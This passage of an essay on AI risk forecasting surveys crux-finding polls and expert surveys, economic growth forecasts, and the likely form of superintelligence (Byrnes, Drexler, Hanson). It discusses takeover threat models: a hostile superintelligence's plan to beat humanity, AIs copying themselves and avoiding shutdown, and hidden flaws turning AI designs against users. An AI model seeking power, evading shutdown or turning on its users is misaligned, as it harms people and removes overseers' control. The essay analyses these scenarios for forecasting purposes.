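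Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a similar mistake. Many people conclude that superintelligence poses no risk to humanity's survival because they find it implausible that AI would escape human control. Nielsen thinks this does not follow, because superintelligence would also make dangerous technologies easier to develop, including for people who want to do harm. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will deal with new dangers as they appear, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. This suggests that a better crux is whether the dangers would arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

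### A poll that excluded nanotechnology

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, ran a series of Twitter polls that ruled out nanotechnology to see whether people still disagreed. Respondents had to assume that a hostile superintelligence existed, was smarter and much faster than people, could copy itself and had access to the internet. Mowshowitz excluded the most common reasons for expecting it to win by stipulating that it could not improve its own intelligence or use nanotechnology or any other fundamentally new technology. He then asked how likely each stage of a deliberately simple plan was to work if the earlier stages had, and finally asked about the whole plan.

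In the final poll, 34.1 per cent of respondents thought the AI was favoured to succeed and 49.1 per cent thought it was not. They remained divided even though nobody could appeal to nanotechnology or to an AI that makes itself smarter. Mowshowitz concluded that only one of the separate questions, whether the AI would face rival superintelligences, was a real crux. On that question, 43.7 per cent favoured the AI and 48.6 per cent did not.

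The respondents chose to answer one writer's polls, so their answers do not show what the public or experts think. Many also seem to have ignored the instruction to assume that earlier stages had worked. Roughly the same 30 per cent doubted each of the later stages, including some that Mowshowitz thought would follow almost automatically. He suspected that they did not really accept that the AI was smarter than people, in which case they were answering about a weaker AI.

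The poll also cannot show how much nanotechnology matters, because Mowshowitz did not ask the same people about an AI that could use it. Measuring a crux requires two forecasts, one assuming the claim is true and one assuming it is false. If 34 per cent had favoured the AI in both cases, nanotechnology would probably not have been a crux for most respondents, but if 80 per cent had favoured an AI that could use nanotechnology, it would have been a crux for many.

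### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a more careful search for cruxes, carried out in April and May 2023 by 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

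The participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10 per cent chance by 2100 and the median worried participant gave it 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risks after the release of GPT-4.

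One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent. Many popular topics did worse. AI's near-term economic effects, for example, did not seem to be a strong crux.

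The worried participants would learn most from finding out whether researchers could make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics would learn most from evidence of new lethal technologies or of AIs seeking power. So research that answered one group's main doubts would often leave the other group's views unchanged.

In their longer-range answers, the two groups almost agreed about how likely very capable AI was to arrive. The median sceptic thought it 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant thought it 88 per cent likely. Yet the worried group thought a catastrophe more than a hundred times as likely as the sceptics did. They mostly disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard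 it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. But the median chance they gave of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, was 40 per cent in the worried group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may therefore disagree mainly about how soon the danger will come.

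The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that large disagreements probably never have one strong crux, because if such a question existed, the two sides would already disagree less. That is convincing for questions people could already have answered, but less so for questions nobody can answer yet, such as how many rounds of experiments a nanofactory would need. Two people can agree about what each answer would imply and still disagree widely until someone finds the answer. The Institute's participants also had to choose questions that would be answered by 2030, so they may have missed stronger cruxes that will take longer to settle.

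*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the EA Forum, praises the project's attempt to list cruxes but criticizes the cruxes for not helping readers improve their models of the world. A number can show that a question matters to someone, but not how the answer would bring about the outcome. Working through a task in the billion-AI thought experiment does show why a step would hold the AIs up, but it does not by itself show how far anyone's forecast should move.

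### Questions from interviews

The Institute also looked for better questions through one-on-one interviews. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events and how much each would raise or lower the final probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts.

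McCaslin and colleagues score questions with a logarithmic measure. If a forecast moves from *p* to *r*, the change counts as

*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)),

and they average this over the possible answers. For a forecast of 30 per cent that will become 60 or 10 per cent, the score is 24 per cent of the maximum, close to the 29 per cent from squared changes. For rare outcomes the two measures differ much more. In an example from the earlier collaboration, a sceptic's forecast of 1 per cent would rise to 3.37 per cent if an event with a 20 per cent chance happened, and would fall to 0.41 per cent if it did not. Learning whether it happened is worth about 9 per cent of the maximum on the logarithmic measure, but only 1.4 per cent on the squared one. The logarithmic measure gives more weight to the fact that the risk would more than triple.

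The best question asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and whether the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.34 per cent of the maximum. The second-best scored 3.55 per cent and asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of rights or services, for example by preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's voters from voting in a national election. The researchers compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and none of the website questions scored above 0.28 per cent. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

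Careful interviewing finds much better questions than popularity does, but even the best one left almost 94 per cent of the uncertainty in place. It also gives late warning, because by the time AI has killed people on a large scale, much of the harm that forecasters hoped to foresee has already happened. The scores are rough because they come from eight people, mostly sceptical about the risk, who gave some of their estimates in under a minute. The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events, whose low probability usually makes them score badly.

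### What kind of disagreement is it?

If people disagreed mainly about values, better forecasts would do little to resolve their disagreements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this by using language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast made about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026. They paired optimistic arguments about human survival with pessimistic ones, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs.

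They then looked for each pair's root disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled all the others. About 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent were forecasts, 19 per cent concerned present facts and 11 per cent concerned values. Forecasts made up almost half of the roots in discussions of jobs. Values mattered more when guests discussed whether AI companions are good for people, because they disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship.

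One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that question would also resolve four of their other disagreements.

The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they made in public may not be why they hold their views. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but language models decided which disagreements were roots. A root also may not be a crux, since Koçak and colleagues did not measure how far settling it would move either speaker's conclusion. Still, their result agrees with the eight-week collaboration, where people had plenty of time to bring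 up their values but differed mostly about what would happen and why.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review traces disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive and what will follow to three questions: whether developers can reach it by training larger versions of present systems, how fast AI would improve after that, and how fast it would change the economy.

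The review also suggests what evidence would help. For the first crux, researchers could watch whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train succeed at new kinds of task. For the speed of improvement, they could track how much AI research AIs do themselves, although more automation might only keep progress at its present rate. The economic crux is harder to settle in advance. AI has had little effect on economic statistics so far, but new technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, so this is consistent with both slow and fast change.

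The billion-AI thought experiment assumes that the AIs already exist, so it avoids the first crux and leaves the economic one. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts because a government cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a given policy would make the event more or less likely. It could tell by comparing two forecasts, one with the policy and one without.

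### The same AI and different economies

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent set of conditional forecasts about AI and the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026. They forecast the United States economy as they expected it to be, and then again assuming that AI would make slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

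In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, outperform all freelance programmers and write prize-winning books. Robots can work in any home or factory. AI and robots do all this as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

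The table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth in 2045–2049. The last column gives the range that a typical member thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

| Group | As they expect AI to develop | If AI progress is rapid | Range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
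| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

When everyone assumed the same AI, the gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts widened from 0.5 percentage points to 1.8. An economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3 per cent doubles in about 13. The individual ranges are much wider than that gap. At 1 per cent a year, doubling takes 70 years, and at 7 per cent it takes ten. No group's median came near the 30 per cent annual growth that some researchers have discussed, although some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent.

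Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the experts' disagreement came from each source. They found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2.5 per cent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 2.64 and 3 per cent, only 0.36 points apart. Now suppose both give it a 14 per cent chance and still expect 2.5 per cent otherwise, but one expects growth of 1 per cent if progress is rapid and the other 7 per cent. Their overall forecasts are 2.29 and 3.13 per cent, more than twice as far apart, even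 though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

The economists' written reasons suggest possible cruxes. Many expected long delays because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population or trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the respondents who predicted the fastest growth tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles. If so, one crux for them may be how much of that science has to wait for experiments, which is also a crux for nanotechnology.

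Some of the remaining disagreement may be about AI. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do in 2030 but not how many AIs there are, so one respondent may have imagined a few million and another several billion. It also leaves open what happens over the following twenty years. A person who expects AI to stop improving in 2030 and one who expects superintelligence by 2035 could both accept the scenario yet forecast very different growth for 2050. A survey could test this by specifying the number, speed and cost of AIs for every year to 2050, then asking the same people to forecast growth again.

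## Which effects cannot be forecast without knowing the form?

Even if a survey specified the number, speed and cost of AIs for every year to 2050, its respondents could still imagine very different worlds. One might picture a single system with its own goal, and another a thousand companies renting out obedient software. The lower-bound argument cannot be used to determine which world would result, because it covers only what a superintelligence could do. What a superintelligence would do, and who would gain or lose, also depends on four features of its form: its goals, whether there is one system or many, who owns and directs them, and how much computing power each needs.

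### What the systems aim at

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) rejects a common reply to warnings about extinction, that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself because nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. He argues that this reply works only for an AI that needs people and has to survive to reach its goals, and he expects AIs to be able to manage without people almost as soon as they reach human level.

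Suppose a forecaster knows that a group of AIs could run the power grid and factories without human help. The AIs could do this whether they meant to free people from dull work or to replace them. The outlook for humanity is very different in the two cases, but learning more about the AIs' abilities would not help the forecaster tell which intention they had.

For some predictions, a forecaster needs to know only whether a system's goals are open-ended, not exactly what they are, but that is still a fact about its form. Money and chips help with almost any large project, so a system with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much as possible, would probably try to get more of both. A system that has to translate one book by Friday has much less reason to do so.

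### One system, many copies or many rivals

Suppose every new AI design has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that turns it against its users. If a billion AIs are all copies of one design, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all have the flaw; otherwise, none does. If they are split equally among ten designs with independent flaws, the chance that at least one design is flawed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, but the chance that most of the ten are flawed is only about one in 7,000.

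On average, 100 million AIs are hostile whether all the AIs share one design or are split among ten. Ten designs are safer if the other AIs can contain a hostile minority, but much more dangerous if 100 million hostile AIs are enough to cause a catastrophe. Real designs would fall between these two cases, since developers who use similar data and methods tend to make similar mistakes.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI project could leave all the others behind (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and smaller if rivals can see and copy what works. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form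 on Earth, while farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought they did so mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted the list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its own output to improve itself.

Forecasters can study some of these factors now, such as how fast ideas spread between companies. But they need to know something about how the AI works to tell whether quality depends on a few crucial choices or on thousands of small ones.

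### Who owns and directs the systems

After a 2018 talk, someone asked Eric Drexler whether people could trust the technology giants to make AI share human values. Drexler (2018) explained in *Reframing Superintelligence* that he worried more about the organisations' own goals.

How owners use their AIs could matter as much as the AIs' abilities. If the owners of a billion AIs assigned 1 per cent of them to medicine, medicine would gain ten million workers, about as many as work in all of research today. If they assigned 0.01 per cent, it would gain 100,000.

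The number of owners also affects who benefits. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $1 in computing and is worth $50 to a customer. If ten companies offer equally good AIs, competition pushes the price towards $1, and the customer gains nearly $49. A single owner could charge $45, and the customer would gain only $5. Genewein and colleagues think it highly likely that the cognitive work today's AIs can do will become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where customers may need the best model, so its owner could keep charging a high price.

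### How much computing each one needs

A capability usually spreads gradually as its cost falls. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing needed for a given job becomes four times cheaper every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the job is dangerous, governments have several years to prepare after the richest companies can do it and before almost anyone can.

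That interval disappears if the first AI able to do the job needs only a gaming graphics card. Companies, criminals and hobbyists could then all have the capability at nearly the same time.

### Byrnes's sudden arrival

Byrnes expects something close to this. He thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. People can do this, he argues, so some learning method must be capable of it. The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, and the genome that holds the instructions for building a brain is fairly small. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that the method is fairly simple and that someone will discover it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

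He guesses that training such an AI would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need

2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^16 = 2 × 10^6 seconds,

or 23 days. The world has millions of such chips. Byrnes therefore expects that tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is public, and that monitoring the largest data centres will help only slightly.

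Bostrom's 2014 book offers a rough formula for how suddenly an AI would improve:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty.

Byrnes estimates that once a brain-like AI did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which thirty researchers could finish within a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years, so progress is fast only because AIs do most of the work. In that scenario, people would see an enormous AI workforce before superintelligence arrived, but in Byrnes's they might see nothing unusual.

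Byrnes expects little warning because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would look worse than a language model until its developers had nearly finished.

Commenters on the post replied that weaker versions would come first and would need far more computing. One of them estimated from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a related program, that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. Whether that increase would slow developers down depends on how much computing the first skilled version uses. If it already fills the largest data centres, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, they would wait one and a half to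 two and a half years. If it uses ten chips, a 300-fold increase would take 3,000, which a large company could assign to it the same day.

Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain must combine many innovations that were each useful alone. There might be 20 of them, and researchers who had found only some would have a weaker or more expensive AI. A third pointed out that people may not find the parts in the order evolution did. For example, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

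Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a commercial reason to expect a smoother change. Companies have little incentive to risk a new method while the old one keeps improving with scale. When the old one stops improving, they will try alternatives, and the new method will probably start at about the level language models had reached and improve at about the same rate. According to the essay, companies could also quickly give a promising method as much computing as it needed, since the data centres already exist. That could make the change more abrupt if the new method used computing far more efficiently than the old one.

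Progress since 2025 is some evidence against Byrnes's view. In February 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he would have underestimated what language models could do if forced to guess earlier. He has stopped saying that they would "plateau", but he still thinks they lack something that people have. Over thousands of years, people built language, science and a world economy with no outside teacher. He doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same.

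Byrnes held to this view after AI began to solve famous mathematical problems. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he compared the new results with AlphaZero, which in 72 hours surpassed everything that people had learned about Go over centuries. Mathematicians already had the concepts they needed to understand the AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which is about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A commenter answered that Go is a poor guide to how fast AI would progress in other fields, because many of them lack its properties. The mathematical results show that language models can make important discoveries, but Byrnes's narrower claim is about whether they can build new concepts on top of one another for years. A better test of that claim would be to leave a group of models to develop a new field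 without human help.

Language models may not be the last form of AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, who does not expect scaling language models alone to produce human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field is back in an "age of research". Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict a true change of method or its effects.

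### Drexler's services

Drexler described a form of superintelligence that is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's. He observed that AI systems come from research and development, and that each performs some task, or service, in a limited time with limited resources. Developers automate one task after another, including those involved in developing AI. Eventually there are superhuman services for every task people do, including developing new services. Together they can do whatever a single general mind could, but no central system has a goal of its own, and Drexler treats agents as products rather than as the center of the system.

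One of Drexler's examples is a translation system. It would translate better if it knew a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, and it could know more than any person, but it would still only turn text in one language into text in another. Other tasks, such as a military campaign, do require planning. Drexler expected the planning system to offer commanders several options, with different effects on enemy forces, civilians and international opinion. The commanders would choose among them, because people in power want to keep it.

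The main danger in Drexler's world comes from people who use AI services to harm or dominate others, whereas in Byrnes's world it comes from the AI's own goals. A government would prepare for the first by watching the users, but for the second it would need to solve a technical problem before the AI existed.

An audience member asked Drexler whether services would turn into agents as they became more general. He answered that many services, including driverless cars, already had to be agents, but that their tasks would be bounded. Another questioner suggested that a system able to learn anything and do everything would be more competitive. Drexler doubted that training one system to do everything was a coherent idea. He asked what single reward could teach a system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot.

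Byrnes disagrees. Eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it. If an AI could do the same, nobody would need to develop a separate service for each job. Tallinn's 2011 objection to Karnofsky also applies here, since a simple program could carry out a planner's advice automatically. Drexler's commanders have time to choose because strategy unfolds slowly, but in a faster contest, a commander who stopped to approve every step might lose to one who did not.

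The AI of 2026 fits neither side's picture exactly. Developers found that a single task, predicting the next word in a huge collection of human writing, can train a model in both chemistry and Greek. One general model now does thousands of jobs, so AI is less divided into separate services than Drexler expected. But companies sell these models as agents that carry out a bounded task and then stop. Liron, who is pessimistic about AI's long-term risks, had expected such agents to be harder to build. He thought that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee might try to reshape the world to make sure it succeeded.

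### What forecasters expected and what developers built

From about 2008 to 2014, forecasters often imagined a program that rewrote its own code. In Byrnes's summary of the scenario, a small team with little computing power builds an unimpressive system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical post, describes the change as happening "in a matter of only days or hours".

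Hanson argued against this in November 2008. He described the worry that "a small team of AI minds, or even a single mind" would rapidly improve itself and take over the world, and compared this scenario with the work of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools meant to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Yet it never became radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thought this was because good tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community".

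Language model developers instead train large networks on human writing, then on selected examples and tasks with rewards. The network's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown steadily for a decade, and algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many small improvements. This is much closer to Hanson's account than to a single program's sudden leap. He also expected leaks of information to keep competitors close together, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated challenges to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

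Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, faults Yudkowsky for expecting superintelligence to come from "a small group rather than a large industry". That forecast was wrong about the AI that exists. Byrnes still expects it to hold for superintelligence, and it could still be right because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

Another early worry was that an AI would follow instructions to the letter, with disastrous results, because it did not understand what people meant. Drexler recalled that when he presented his ideas at DeepMind in 2017, co-founder Shane Legg remarked, "There's an assumption that we have superintelligence without common sense." Today's language models usually understand what people mean. But a system can understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else, so a superintelligence could still have dangerous aims.

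The expectation that AI would speed up its own development has held up well, although not through each AI improving itself. Drexler predicted in 2018 that AIs would instead advance the technology as a whole. AIs now write code for their developers and help produce training data for later models. In November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The forecasts that lasted mostly relied on what any developer would want or on how inventions usually develop, while those that failed depended more on how the AI would work. These are only a few cases, and such examples are easy to pick in hindsight. But they suggest that forecasters should check whether each prediction would still follow if the AI worked differently.

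### Fixing one form in detail

Hanson later took the opposite approach, assuming one form and deriving as much as he could from it. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. He calls these minds "ems". Each em has the memories, skills and feelings of the person whose brain it copies, so Hanson can apply what economists and psychologists know about people.

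His forecast of wages is an example. Suppose an em lawyer costs $1 an hour to run and clients pay $100. Anyone who runs another copy can earn up to $99 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition brings the price, and with it the em's wage, down to roughly the $1 running cost, unless a law or a monopoly limits copying. Using many such arguments, Hanson predicts dense cities full of computers, a population copied mostly from a few hundred very productive people, and an economy that doubles every month or so, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. He also forecasts the ems' friendships, religion and attitudes to death.

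This much detail makes mistakes easier to find. An engineer can check whether such a city could be cooled, and an economist can check the argument about wages. But the forecast depends on brain emulations, or ems, arriving first. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, the full forecast is at most 10 per cent likely to be right, however good the reasoning. Language models are now far closer to human level than ems are.

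Some of Hanson's conclusions could still be right if brain emulations ("ems") never arrive. His argument about wages requires only cheap copying and competing owners, so it applies to a billion human-level AIs of any design. His forecasts about friendship and religion require minds much like ours. The kind of AI Byrnes expects would learn as a brain does, but it would not have a particular person's memories and might lack human social instincts. Its wages could fall as Hanson predicted, but its social life, if any, could be nothing like that of ems.
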